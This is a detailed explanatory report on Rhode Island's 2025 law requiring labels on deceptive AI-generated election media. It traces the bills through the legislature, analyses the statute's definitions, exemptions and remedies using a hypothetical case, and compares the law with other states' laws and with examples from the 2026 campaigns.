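# Rhode Island's law on deepfakes in election communications

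## How the bills became law, 2024 to 2025

Rhode Island's law on deepfakes in election communications, Chapter 17-30 of the state's General Laws, took effect on July 2, 2025. It requires candidates, parties, political committees and independent spenders to put a notice on deceptive synthetic images, recordings and videos that they distribute within 90 days of an election. A candidate depicted in such material can sue if the notice is missing. A first bill passed the state House of Representatives in 2024 with no votes against it, then died in a Senate committee. A narrower bill passed both chambers of the General Assembly in 2025.

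A deepfake is a realistic but false image, recording or video of a real person, usually made with AI. The law uses the term "synthetic media", which covers material that would convince a reasonable viewer or listener that someone did or said something they did not. In a well-known election example from January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's presidential primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined a Democratic political consultant $6 million over the call, according to the Rhode Island PBS article *After Winning Over House for Second Year, Fate of Election Deepfakes Bill*.

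Rhode Island legislators often introduce the same proposal as companion bills, one in the House and one in the Senate. Each bill goes first to a committee in its own chamber. After the hearing, the committee may vote to hold the bill "for further study". This sometimes ends the bill, but the committee can take it up again later in the session. Committees held all four deepfake bills of 2024 and 2025 for further study at their first hearings, and three later came back in a rewritten form. The rewritten text, called a Substitute A or Sub A, replaces the bill as introduced. After one chamber passes a bill, the other must pass it too, a step legislators call passage in concurrence.

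### The 2024 bill

Representative Jacquelyn Baginski, a Democrat from Cranston, introduced H 7387 on January 31, 2024, with fellow Democrats J. Brien, Arthur Corvese and Solomon. Secretary of State Gregg Amore, whose department handles the state's ballots, had requested the bill. Amore and John Marion of Common Cause Rhode Island, which works on election and ethics rules, submitted testimony at the House hearing on March 26. FastDemocracy's *Relating to Elections -- Deceptive and Fraudulent Synthetic Media in Election Communications* (2024) also lists submissions from the American Civil Liberties Union of Rhode Island and the CCIA, a technology trade group. The committee held the bill that day and recommended a substitute version, Sub A, on April 23.

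The rewrite was more favorable to the technology industry than the original bill. As introduced, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Relating to Elections -- Deceptive and Fraudulent Synthetic Media in Election Communications* (2024) applied to any "person, corporation, political action committee, or other entity" that distributed a deceptive deepfake, with no exemption for online platforms. The Sub A applied only to the "creator" of the material, and its definition of that term excluded developers of AI tools. It also exempted interactive computer services, the federal term for websites, social networks and similar services that give many users access to a server.

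The House took up the Sub A on May 2. Representative Shanley, who chaired the committee, offered one floor amendment, which the Rhode Island House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2024) prints in full. It inserted "computer" and deleted "provider" so that the exemption for online services matched the federal term. The House adopted the amendment 70 to 0 and passed the bill by the same count, with five members not voting. Corvese and Jennifer Stewart, a Democrat from Pawtucket, seconded the motion to pass the bill. Stewart cast the only vote against the next year's bill.

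Louis DiPalma, a Democrat from Middletown, sponsored the Senate companion bill, S 2456, with nine co-sponsors, one of them a Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee held it for further study on March 7, eight weeks before the House vote, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2024) shows no later action. The House bill reached the same committee on May 13, and LegiScan's *RI H7387* (2024) lists nothing after that.

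A year later, Amore told a reporter that broadcasters and technology companies had feared lawsuits over AI advertisements that ran on their stations or platforms without the proper label. This explanation fits the broadcasters better than the technology companies. Under the text that passed the House, a station that took money to air a deepfake was exempt only if it had made "a good faith effort" to establish that the depiction was not synthetic, which amounts to a duty to vet political advertisements. A station could have argued that the bill did not cover it because it was not a "creator", but an opponent could have replied that a conditional exemption implies liability for anyone who fails the condition. Social networks and AI developers already had the protection they needed in the House text. Streaming services were less secure, because one that selects its own programmes is more like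 a television channel than a website of users' posts.

### What changed in the text

Baginski introduced a new bill, H 5872, on February 28, 2025, again at Amore's request. The definition of synthetic media, the 90-day window, the form of the label and the exemption for satire and parody carried over almost word for word, but the list of people responsible for a deepfake changed. The table shows the House bill at four stages, ending with the enacted text.

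| Version | Who must label | Whom a candidate can sue | Broadcasters | Online services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H 7387 as introduced, January 2024 | Any person or entity | For damages, whoever created the material; for an injunction (a court order to stop), no defendant specified | Exempt in news coverage that flags the doubt; exempt for paid material after a good-faith check | No exemption for platforms |
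| H 7387 Sub A as amended, May 2024 | The "creator", meaning any person or entity that uses AI or other digital technology to generate the material | The creator | As above | Interactive computer services exempt |
| H 5872 as introduced, February 2025 | Candidates, their committees, parties, political action committees and independent spenders | The same political actors | News exemption as above; exempt for paid material without actual knowledge that it is synthetic | Interactive computer services exempt |
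| H 5872 Sub A, enacted July 2025 | The same political actors | The same political actors | Exempt unless acting as a political action committee or independent spender | Interactive computer services exempt; mobile apps and streaming services exempt on the broadcasters' terms |

The largest change removed ordinary citizens as possible defendants. Under the General Assembly's amended 2024 text, a student who made a fake video of a mayor and posted it without a label in October would have broken the law. Under the 2025 law, the student would not be liable under chapter 17-30 unless the video involved an independent expenditure, meaning spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any campaign.

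The narrowed law may not cover something like the New Hampshire robocall, the example that best explains why a state might want a law on election deepfakes. A consultant who generated such a call on his own initiative would have counted as a "creator" in 2024. The 2025 law would cover the call only if a candidate or political committee was responsible for it, or if the money spent on it counted as an independent expenditure. It is debatable whether paying for a message that tells people to stay home counts as spending against a candidate.

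Broadcasters gained the most. The General Assembly's first text of 2025 replaced the good-faith check with a test of actual knowledge, so a station no longer had to investigate but still could not knowingly air a paid deepfake. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Relating to Elections -- Deceptive and Fraudulent Synthetic Media in Election Communications* (2025), the enacted Sub A, dropped that test too. A station may now knowingly air a campaign's unlabelled deepfake, and only the campaign is liable. If Amore was right about what stopped the 2024 bill, the second one needed this concession to pass.

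Two public descriptions of the new text were inaccurate. The Sub A names mobile applications and streaming services only to exempt them, but Rhode Island PBS reported that the bill expanded disclosure requirements to AI advertisements on those services. A campaign's own advertisements needed a label in any medium under both years' bills. The text also binds independent spenders, who by definition coordinate with no campaign, so the Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *House passes Chairwoman Baginski's bill to prohibit synthetic media* (2025) was too narrow in describing a ban on people "associated with a rival campaign".

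### The supporters' case

DiPalma argued that deepfakes would reach Rhode Island's elections and that the state should have rules in place before they did. He acknowledged to the reporter that "nothing has happened here yet", and nobody else who spoke for the bill claimed otherwise. He also predicted that the bill would pass very quickly once a deepfake appeared in a local election, a fair criticism of colleagues who had let it die the year before. The technology was also getting easier to use. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Bill to prohibit synthetic media 90 days before elections signed into law* (2025), he said that anyone could type a sentence or two into a program and get a realistic false representation of a candidate.

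In a letter to the House committee on March 18, 2025, Marion cited a 2012 Rhode Island law as a precedent. The state passed it in response to the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which freed corporations and unions to spend without limit on independent political advertising. The law made outside groups report their donations and spending to the state's elections panel and put financial disclosures in their advertisements. Marion recalled that the state had not yet seen large sums of "dark money", meaning political spending from undisclosed donors, when it passed the law. That money arrived in 2014, when the rules were already in place.

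This is a good argument about timing, but the two laws are less alike than it suggests. The 2012 law requires a group to say who paid for its message, while the 2025 law places a heavier burden on the speaker by requiring a campaign to announce that the message itself contains content manipulated or generated by AI. The forecast was also less safe in 2025 than it had been in 2012. The Rhode Island PBS story that carried Marion's comparison also described the record of AI in the 2024 elections as mixed. Its more positive example came from Tokyo, where an obscure candidate for governor used AI to answer 8,600 questions from voters and finished fifth in a field of 56.

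Amore's main argument was that the bill demanded little. Campaigns could still use AI, and the bill created no crime. "We're not designing a felony here," he said. Voters would simply learn, in the 90 days before an election, how the material they saw had been made. After the session ended, he said in the Rhode Island Department of State's *Secretary of State Gregg M. Amore Statement on End of Legislative Session* (2025) that deepfakes deprive the public of accurate information it needs for important decisions, and that Rhode Island would join 25 states with laws on synthetic media.

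In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *House passes Rep. Baginski's bill to prohibit synthetic media* (2024), Baginski called the making of fake recordings to fool voters "malicious deception" and said that her bill would protect both voters and the First Amendment rights of "digital creators". The press office reissued the statement word for word three times in 2025, although the bill had changed. The 2024 version regulated the same creators whose rights she promised to protect. The 2025 version no longer covered most of them, which made her promise much easier to defend. The ACLU of Rhode Island opposed the bill on First Amendment grounds in both years.

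### Passage in 2025

H 5872 went through the House the same way as its predecessor. The State Government and Elections Committee heard it on March 18, held it for further study, and recommended the Sub A on April 3. The full House voted on May 8.

The Rhode Island House of Representatives passed the bill 66 to 1, according to its *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025). Press accounts gave the result as 64 to 1, most likely because two absent members, Kathleen Fogarty and Brian Patrick Kennedy, asked to have their votes recorded in favour by proxy, and the House majority leader announced their request later in the sitting. Both Democrats and Republicans voted for the bill, including the Republican minority leader. Shanley was the only member who spoke on it.

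Stewart, who had seconded the broader bill a year earlier, voted no. She did not immediately answer the reporter's request for an explanation, so her change of mind is hard to interpret. Corvese, a sponsor in 2024, filed a sworn conflict-of-interest statement and took no part in the vote. His son-in-law is a policy director for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The press reported that Corvese abstained, but the journal lists him as recused, meaning he stepped aside because of the conflict.

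The bill then went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where the 2024 version had died. DiPalma had introduced the companion, S 816, on March 14 with nine co-sponsors: Gallo, Tikoian, LaMountain, Felag, Patalano, Appollonio, Raptakis, McKenney and Euer. Matthew LaMountain, who had not sponsored S 2456, chaired the committee, but it still held S 816 for further study on March 20 and left it there for almost three months. On the day of the House vote, Senate President Valarie Lawson said only that she planned to review the testimony and talk to LaMountain.

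The remaining steps came in the last days of the session. On June 18 the committee recommended a substitute version (Sub A) of S 816, along with the House bill, H 5872. The Senate passed S 816 on June 20 by 35 to 0, with three members not voting, according to a Rhode Island Senate vote sheet (2025), which notes that the Senate's journal is the official record. The House passed S 816 in concurrence the same day, completing its passage, according to Open States' *SB 816* (2025). The Senate concurred on H 5872 on June 21, according to Open States' *HB 5872* (2025). Open States gives no count for either concurrence vote.

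Both bills went to Governor McKee on June 27, and he signed them on July 2. They became chapters 409 and 410 of the Public Laws of 2025 and took effect immediately, 14 months after the House first voted for the idea. As of January 2026, the history note in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *§ 17-30-4. Severability* (2025), the new chapter's last section, listed those two acts and no amendments.

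## What the law requires, exempts and allows candidates to sue for

Chapter 17-30, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Deceptive and Fraudulent Synthetic Media in Election Communications* (2025), bans certain synthetic media in election communications but makes an exception for labelled material. Whether the ban covers a recording depends on whether it is synthetic media, whether a covered distributor knew or should have known what it was, and whether the 90-day window was open. If those conditions are met, the next questions are whether the recording was properly labelled or exempt and, if not, who can sue. No known court ruling interprets the chapter, so answers on unclear points are interpretations of its wording rather than court holdings.

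In a hypothetical case, a party committee posts a three-minute audio recording on its website on August 20, 2026. On the recording, the other party's candidate for mayor of a Rhode Island city seems to offer a builder a paving contract in return for donations. The conversation never took place. The committee's outside consultant cloned her voice from her speeches, and the recording has no label.

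### Is it synthetic media?

The definition covers an image, audio recording or video recording of a person's appearance, speech or conduct that someone has intentionally manipulated to create a "realistic but false" result. The tool can be a generative adversarial network, an older AI technique that trains one model to make fakes and another to detect them, "or other digital technology", which includes newer AI generators and ordinary editing software. The chapter does not cover a made-up quotation in a printed leaflet.

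The material must also meet two conditions. It must appear to a reasonable person to show a real individual in an event that "did not occur in reality". It must also give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than they would get from "the unaltered, original version". The second condition excludes trivial edits, such as brightening a photograph or cutting a cough from a speech.

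The fake conversation with the builder easily meets the first part. The second is harder to apply because the consultant invented the whole exchange, so there is no original to compare it with. The committee could also argue that nobody can "manipulate" a recording that never existed, in which case the chapter would cover a doctored speech but not an invented conversation, which is usually worse. But the label provision refers to material "manipulated or generated" by AI, and "generated" would have little purpose if the chapter excluded invented material. A court could reasonably compare the fake with what the candidate really said, which in this case is nothing. That seems the better reading, though the definition could have made it explicit.

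A second drafting problem is that the law bans "deceptive and fraudulent synthetic media, as defined in subsection (b)", but subsection (b) defines only "synthetic media". Either everything that meets the definition is automatically deceptive and fraudulent, or a candidate who sues must also prove deception and fraud. The ACLU of Rhode Island, in a March 2025 letter quoted by Rhode Island PBS, took the wording to suggest the first reading and objected to it. The official explanation attached to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Deceptive and Fraudulent Synthetic Media in Election Communications* (2024) also described a ban on "using synthetic media", with no further test. This is weak evidence for the first reading, because the 2024 bill failed and the brief explanation of its 2025 successor does not address the point.

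The choice between the two readings matters most for fakes that flatter a candidate. For example, a candidate's own committee might release a realistic video in which he addresses voters in fluent Portuguese, a language he does not speak. On the first reading, the video needs a label, because the definition does not require that the material harm anyone. On the second, the committee could argue that a translated speech deceives voters about his language skills but defrauds nobody. The recording of the mayoral candidate would probably meet the definition on either reading, because it attributes to her a corrupt bargain she never made.

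### Is the distributor covered, and did it know?

The chapter applies only to candidates, parties, political committees and independent spenders. In the example, it covers the party committee, and it covers the consultant only if they belong to one of those groups.

How the law applies to outside groups depends mostly on the definition of an independent expenditure in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *§ 17-25-3. Definitions*. The spending must either expressly urge people to vote for or against a particular candidate or ballot question, or be the "functional equivalent" of such advocacy, meaning that a reasonable person could interpret it only that way. The definition sets no minimum amount.

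The law leaves out most unpaid online posts. An online communication counts only if someone paid to place it on another person's website, or if it appears on a website whose primary purpose is express advocacy. A donor could therefore spend $50,000 producing a convincing fake, post it free on a personal social media account and argue that no independent expenditure took place. This is a serious gap, because a free post can reach more voters than a paid advertisement. An opponent might reply that a donor who also buys billboards is already a "person or entity making an independent expenditure" and must label everything, including the free post. The wording permits that reading but does not clearly require it.

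Advertisements that attack a politician without asking for a vote may also fall outside Chapter 17-30. The state's campaign finance law has a separate category for them, "electioneering communication", which covers certain material that identifies a candidate shortly before an election and can reach at least 2,000 people in the district. Chapter 17-30 does not mention that category. If an outside group aired a deepfake of a mayor insulting pensioners and told viewers to phone city hall, a court would have to decide whether the advertisement amounted to a call to vote against the mayor.

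The campaign finance law narrows these gaps a little because it defines a political action committee to include any two people who accept contributions to advocate a candidate's election or defeat. Chapter 17-30 does not expressly adopt that definition, but a court would probably look to it. Two friends who raise money to defeat a candidate and then post an unlabelled fake could therefore be covered, even though the post was free.

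The campaign finance law defines "public office" as a state, municipal, school or district office, so an outside group could argue that spending on a congressional race is not an independent expenditure. A congressional candidate would have a weaker argument, because chapter 17-30 does not use that definition for candidates. *Dave Talan’s embrace of A.I. reveals a “glaringly hallucinated” Providence* (Eil, 2026) describes the AI-generated posts of one such candidate, the Republican Vic Mellor.

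A covered distributor breaks the law only if it "knows or should know" that the material is deceptive and fraudulent synthetic media. The party committee knew, since it ordered the recording. If an anonymous supporter had sent it the file, the candidate would have to show that a reasonably careful committee would have recognized the fake. The chapter lists no checks a committee could run to protect itself from that claim.

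### Was the 90-day window open?

The ban applies within 90 days of "any election" in which candidates for elective office "will appear on a ballot". The Rhode Island General Assembly's *§ 17-1-2. Definitions* defines "election" to include party primaries for all the state's election laws, and its *§ 17-15-43. Applicability of election law* repeats the rule, so each primary has its own 90-day period.

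The 2026 primary took place on Wednesday, September 9. It had been scheduled for September 8, the day after Labor Day, but local officials wanted more time to set up over 400 polling places, according to Kruesi (2026), in *Rhode Island shifts its primary to Wednesday, Sept. 9*. Governor McKee approved the change in April, and the Rhode Island Department of State's *RI Department of State Reminds Voters of Upcoming Registration, Disaffiliation Deadlines* (2026) repeated the new date in August. The 90-day window before the primary therefore opened on June 11. The department's calendar put the general election on November 3, so its window opened on August 5. Because the two windows overlapped for five weeks, campaigns had to label synthetic media continuously from June 11 to November 3. The fake recording of August 20 fell within both windows.

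The phrase "any election" may reach further than legislators intended, because it doesn't limit the window to elections in which the person depicted is running. When the law took effect on July 2, 2025, Central Falls was six days from a special election for a city council seat. Special elections for a state Senate seat and two seats on the Coventry Town Council were due on August 5, according to Rhode Island PBS's *What Voters, Candidates Need to Know About Coventry, Central Falls*. Read literally, the law required even a campaign in Newport to label its synthetic media because of those local contests. A court might add a limit so that the window covers only elections that concern the distributor or the person depicted. No window opens for a ballot with only a referendum, which has no candidates, or for financial town meetings and elections of officers for fire, water and sewer districts,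 which the general definition excludes.

The chapter also leaves unclear what the 90-day window covers. "Within 90 days of" an election could include the weeks after it, when candidates may be disputing a recount, although "will appear on a ballot" suggests a vote still to come. The chapter doesn't define "distribute" either. If a committee posted a fake in May and it was still online on June 11, a candidate could argue that the committee was still distributing it. The committee would answer that it had distributed the file once, before the window opened. Labeling or removing the post would be safer than relying on that answer.

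### Is there a valid label?

A disclosure makes the distribution lawful if the material "includes" a statement that it "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". The form depends on the medium:

- **Images and videos with other text:** the label must be easily readable by the average viewer and no smaller than the largest other text in the material.
- **Images and videos without other text:** the label must be easily readable by the average viewer.
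- **All videos:** the label must stay on screen for the whole video.
- **Audio with no feasible visual disclosure:** a speaker must read the label clearly, at a speed and pitch that the average listener can easily hear, at the beginning and the end. If the audio runs for more than two minutes, the label must also come in between, at intervals of no more than two minutes.

For the three-minute recording, the spoken version would need at least three labels. The committee could put one at the start, one at the end and one between the one-minute and two-minute marks. A single middle label at 30 seconds would not be enough, because it would leave two and a half minutes before the last label.

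The law requires spoken labels only where "no visual disclosure is feasible", a condition that was not in the 2024 bill when Baginski introduced it. The committee might therefore argue that a written notice beside the play button on its website would have been enough. But the recording itself must include the disclosure, and a notice on the web page would be lost as soon as someone shared the audio file. It is also unclear whether the size rules for visual media apply to such a notice. A cautious committee would use both written and spoken disclosures. The committee in the example used neither, so it has no defense under this provision.

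If the committee had released the recording as a video with "CORRUPT" in giant letters, the label would have needed letters at least as large and would have had to stay on screen for all three minutes, leaving little room for anything else. The size rule is also the part of the labeling requirement most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

The required wording does not fit all the material that the chapter covers. The definition includes fakes made with any digital technology, but the label must name artificial intelligence. If an editor used ordinary software to cut the word "not" out of a candidate's sentence, the result could count as synthetic media. To comply, the campaign would have to tell voters, falsely, that AI had manipulated it. An accurate label such as "edited video" would inform voters better but might not comply. The label must also say that "the image" was manipulated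 or generated, even when the material is an audio recording. A court would probably accept "this recording" instead.

### Does an exemption apply?

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *§ 17-30-3. Application* (2025) lists four exemptions. Radio and television stations, cable and satellite operators, mobile applications and streaming services are exempt unless they distribute the material as a political action committee or independent spender. News websites, newspapers and magazines are exempt if they clearly state that the material does not accurately represent what the candidate said or did. Satire and parody are exempt without any label, and so are interactive computer services.

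The 2025 law applies only to political actors, so an ordinary newspaper is outside the ban whether or not it flags a deepfake as fake. Most of these exemptions therefore matter mainly where a media business might also count as a political actor.

Because of that overlap, a party that released a fake through its own campaign app could claim the exemption for mobile applications and streaming services. That exemption excludes political action committees and independent spenders but does not mention candidates or party committees. The party committee in the example could also claim that its website is an interactive computer service, because the broad definition in *47 USCS § 230* requires only that a service give multiple users access to a server. Either argument would let a campaign avoid the law by publishing its own material, so a court would have good reason to reject both. The state exemption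 might protect more than the federal immunity for online services, which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not cover content that a service developed itself. Rhode Island borrowed the federal definition of the service but not that limit.

The chapter does not define satire or parody, and it does not require that listeners recognize the joke. The committee might call its recording satire, but the recording imitates a secretly taped conversation and contains nothing to suggest comedy. Adding a label after complaints began would not make it a parody.

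Another provision protects people who detect, respond to or investigate fraud and other deceptive activities. The mayoral candidate could rely on it if she replayed the recording to show voters it was false.

### Who can sue, and for what?

The candidate can ask a court for an injunction ordering the committee to stop distributing the recording. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *§ 17-30-2. Right of action* (2025) allows this remedy against any covered political actor, even one that did not make the fake. Her main concern would be speed, because the recording was posted only 20 days before the primary and the chapter sets no deadline for a hearing or a decision. If the same recording appeared on the last weekend of October, an order might come too late to help her.

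She can also seek damages. General damages compensate for harm such as injury to reputation, while special damages cover specific losses that she can prove, such as donations that supporters withdrew. The committee has a better defense here, because the damages provision ends with the words "that generated the synthetic media". It could argue that the consultant generated the recording and the committee only posted it. The consultant is not on the list of people a candidate can sue. If a court accepted both points, a party could avoid damages by hiring someone else to make its deepfakes.

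The candidate could reply that the committee generated the recording through its consultant, who acted on its instructions. She could also argue that "that generated" grammatically describes only the last item in the list, the independent spender, so party committees would be liable for damages whether or not they generated the material. The first argument is more convincing, since it is hard to see why legislators would have held independent spenders to a different rule. But it would not help her against a committee that knowingly reposted a stranger's fake. In that case, she could probably get an injunction but no damages.

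The injunction provision refers to synthetic media "in violation of" the ban, but the damages provision omits those words, which is another slip. Read alone, the damages provision would let a candidate claim damages for a properly labelled fake, or for one distributed a year before any election. But the next subsection refers to actions "alleging a violation of this chapter", so a court would probably require a violation for damages too.

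In either kind of case, the candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. That standard is higher than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court may award reasonable attorneys' fees and costs to "a prevailing party", so a candidate who sues before she can prove a recording's origin could have to pay the committee's. The fee rule appears in the subsection on damages, so it is uncertain whether it applies when she asks only for an injunction. The subsection also preserves her other remedies, so she could bring a defamation claim as well.

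No public body has a duty to act for the candidate. Chapter 17-30 creates no crime or fine, and it gives the state Board of Elections no power to investigate a deepfake or order its removal. Rhode Island's campaign finance chapter separately requires independent spenders to report to the board once their spending passes $1,000 in a calendar year. A group could therefore have to report what it paid for a deepfake, but the board would have no authority under chapter 17-30 over the missing label.

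Because only a depicted candidate can sue under the chapter, there are some prohibited fakes that nobody can sue over under it. Suppose the party committee had imitated a city's elections director and told voters that a polling place had closed. The law firm Orrick describes the ban as covering deepfakes of candidates, but the definition refers to "an individual", which would include the director. The news exemption gives Orrick's narrower reading some support, since it refers only to the speech or conduct of "the candidate". On the wider reading, the committee would have broken the law, but the director could not sue under the chapter, and neither could the voters who stayed home or the candidate who lost their votes. The secretary of state could sue over a fake of himself even in a year when he was not running, because the chapter counts current office holders as candidates.

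## Other states' laws and the 2026 campaigns

Most states with laws on election deepfakes adopted them in 2024 or later, as Rhode Island did in 2025. California and Texas were the first, in 2019. In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws. Of these, 28 required a disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some election deepfakes even when labelled, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). That article, by an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, appeared in October but used the June count.

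The total includes two laws that were no longer in force. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) uses the same organization's data and counts 29 laws in effect and two that courts had struck down, in California and Hawaii. That leaves 26 disclosure laws in effect, including Rhode Island's.

Rhode Island's disclosure law requires one statement that AI manipulated or generated the material. Colorado and Utah require details such as who made the deepfake, when, and how they edited it. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, which viewers do not see, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The firm says Montana and Virginia take a different approach by giving people something like a property right in their own face and voice. A candidate there could sue over an AI imitation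 much as a company sues over a copied trademark.

The table compares Rhode Island with six other states. Texas's ban is in section 255.004 of its Election Code, and Minnesota's is in section 609.771 of its statutes. Michigan's rule is in section 168.932f of its compiled laws, New York's is in section 14-106 of its Election Law, and Oregon's is in SB 1571, a 2024 act.

| State | Ban or label | Window | Who is bound | Who enforces | Penalty |
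|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | Label | 90 days | Candidates, parties, political committees, independent spenders | The depicted candidate, by lawsuit | Injunction, damages, possibly legal fees |
| Texas | Ban, video only | 30 days | Anyone who makes a deepfake video and has it published to hurt a candidate or sway an election | Prosecutors | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| Minnesota | Ban | 90 days before a party's nominating convention; from the start of absentee voting before a primary or general election | Anyone who spreads a deepfake without consent to hurt a candidate or sway an election | Prosecutors; the person depicted can seek an injunction | Up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine for a basic offense |
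| Michigan | Label | 90 days | Anyone who knowingly distributes a deepfake to harm a candidate and deceive voters | Prosecutors; candidates can seek an injunction | Up to 90 days in jail and a $500 fine for a first offense |
| New York | Label | None | Any person, campaign or organization with actual knowledge | The depicted candidate, by lawsuit; the Board of Elections takes complaints | Injunction and legal costs in a candidate's lawsuit |
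| Oregon | Label | None | Those responsible for a campaign communication | Secretary of State | Civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Massachusetts | No law; the House passed one bill of each kind | 90 days in the proposed ban | No one yet | No one yet | None yet |

Rhode Island's pre-election window is fairly typical, but its law covers fewer people than most other states' laws and gives no public official a role in enforcement. A private citizen who posts a deepfake of a candidate could face prosecution in Texas, Minnesota or Michigan, but not in Rhode Island.

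A ban that applies only shortly before an election can miss videos posted earlier in the campaign. On January 21, 2026, Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted an AI-generated video of Representative Wesley Hunt, a rival in the Republican Senate primary, as a "show dog". The video had no disclosure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Cornyn posted it 41 days before the March 3 primary, outside Texas's 30-day ban. A 90-day window would have included it, although few viewers could have mistaken it for a real event.

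Maryland's ban, which took effect on June 1, 2026, looks like the harshest of the three. It applies all year, and a conviction can bring five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. But according to the Kansas Press Association article, a prosecutor must prove that the person knowingly or recklessly produced materially false information, with an aim such as influencing how someone votes. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, so misleading people about a candidate is not automatically enough. The law does not define that harm.

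Maryland's law covers a fake of an elections director announcing that a polling place has closed, which Rhode Island's does not. After a credible report of such a fake, the state's top election administrator would have to correct the false information publicly and could ask a court to order its removal.

A Louisiana law from May 2026 requires campaign calls that use AI to reproduce a public figure's voice to open with a disclosure. The state's ethics board can impose a $2,500 fine for a first violation. The law is much better suited than Rhode Island's to calls like the New Hampshire robocall of 2024.

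Massachusetts had no rules on deepfakes for the 2026 campaigns. In February its House almost unanimously passed two bills, one to ban maliciously deceptive campaign media within 90 days of an election and one to require labels on AI-generated political advertisements. Both were still in the Senate in late August, and there is no known vote on either since. Early in the year Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor, posted a fake radio advertisement on Instagram with an AI imitation of Governor Maura Healey's voice. His caption presented it as what her advertisements might sound like "if she was honest", according to WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026). Rhode Island's law would probably not have stopped him, because he posted the advertisement months before the primary and could have called it parody.

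By the end of October, several Massachusetts candidates for governor and the Legislature were using AI-generated video, audio and photos, as Lehman (2026) reported in *AI-generated campaign ads raise concerns about misleading voters ahead of elections*.

### Rhode Island's first statewide elections under the law

The best-known Rhode Island example came from Vic Mellor, the Republican who ran against Representative Seth Magaziner in the 2nd Congressional District. Antonia Noori Farzan, a reporter for the *Providence Journal*, described his advertisement on Ocean State Media's *Lively 8/28/2026* (2026), whose transcript spells his name "Miller". The advertisement begins with what looks like ordinary footage of Magaziner giving a speech. The picture then zooms in and, after a small cut, shows a room of AI-generated men in suits counting stacks of cash, suggesting that they are his real audience.

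Farzan said it was the first advertisement she had seen with the disclosure that the 2025 law requires. But she said the disclosure "flashes" at the end, along with a line saying who had paid. The law requires the disclosure to stay on screen for the whole video, so if the law applied to this advertisement, the disclosure did not comply.

The law probably did not apply to Mellor's advertisement. The men with the cash are not real people, and Magaziner really did give a speech. His best argument would be that, by changing his audience to a room of financiers, the edit showed conduct that never happened. That argument works only if a reasonable viewer would take the scene literally, and Farzan thought it was obvious that the men did not exist. Ted Nesi, the politics editor at the television station WPRI, said he had imagined the law applying to something cruder, such as a video of Magaziner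 saying he loved Trump. Farzan compared the scene to an attack advertisement with a hired actor, only cheaper, and the program's host, Jim Hummel, said Mellor had made the same point. Few people would call the version with actors a deepfake. Mellor's campaign seems to have added a label that was not required and that would not have met the law's requirements if one had been needed.

Mellor kept using AI. A later advertisement attacked Magaziner on transgender issues and for living outside the district, among other things. Eil quotes Mellor telling the news site GoLocalProv that the public response had been "overwhelmingly" positive. "AI gives us another way to communicate directly with voters, without that filter," Mellor said, referring to the news media.

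Eil found other candidates using AI in ways the law barely covers. Elaine Pelino, who lost the Republican primary for governor, posted images of herself as Glinda the Good Witch and as a superhero flying over Providence. Nobody would think either scene was real. Dave Talan, the Republican candidate for mayor of Providence, had five ChatGPT images of the city on his website, including a street scene meant to show Federal Hill that matched no street there. Those images could mislead someone who did not know Providence, but the law's definition covers only false depictions of people. Talan said he cared more about the site's substance, apparently meaning its text.

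A real photograph can be more misleading than any of these. On the same broadcast, the panel recalled one of the Providence politician John Goncalves beside Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that made it look as if she had endorsed him, though she had not. The chapter does not cover real photographs used out of context.

Farzan thought campaigns were still being cautious, partly because AI images put some voters off. She saw more of this material coming from members of the general public, and pointed out that the law mostly does not apply to them. Among candidates, she had noticed AI more in minor races, where those who cannot afford a graphic designer use it for flyers.

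She also doubted that a lawsuit could help a candidate in time, since the election might be over before a court heard the case. No lawsuit under the chapter is publicly known from the primary or the general election, so nobody has tested how quickly a Rhode Island court would act. Hummel guessed that legislators had chosen the courts because the elections board did not want more work, but he offered no evidence.

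She also worried about proof. When her newspaper ran some candidates' answers through different AI detectors, one gave a score of 7% and another 75%. This is a good reason to distrust the detectors, but it is less of a problem for the law. The answers were written, and the chapter does not cover written text. A candidate suing over a fake video would mainly have to show that the event never happened, and the candidate's own testimony, a diary or the original footage might do that. Proving who was behind the video would often be harder.

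### Can the law bind a candidate for Congress?

Mellor won the Republican nomination in the September 9 primary, as Castro (2026) reported in *Magaziner calls a press conference to vilify his 'J6er' opponent*. Because he was running for federal office, he could have argued that the state had no power to regulate his advertisements.

The wording of the state law is mostly against Mellor, because *R.I. Gen. Laws § 17-1-2* counts the choice of "senator or representatives in congress" as a state election. An outside group would have a better argument, because *§ 17-25-4* applies the campaign finance law, including its definition of an independent expenditure, to state, municipal and district elections. The odd result could be that Mellor would have to label a deepfake of Magaziner, while an independent group could run the same one without a label.

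Federal law is the bigger obstacle. The Federal Election Campaign Act, which governs money in congressional and presidential races, overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Read literally, the Act would override even state laws against voting fraud in those races, so the Federal Election Commission interprets it more narrowly in its regulations. Under those regulations, federal law controls how political committees register, what they report, and how much they can raise and spend, while the states keep control of matters such as voting fraud and how candidates qualify for the ballot. The regulations do not mention labels on deepfakes.

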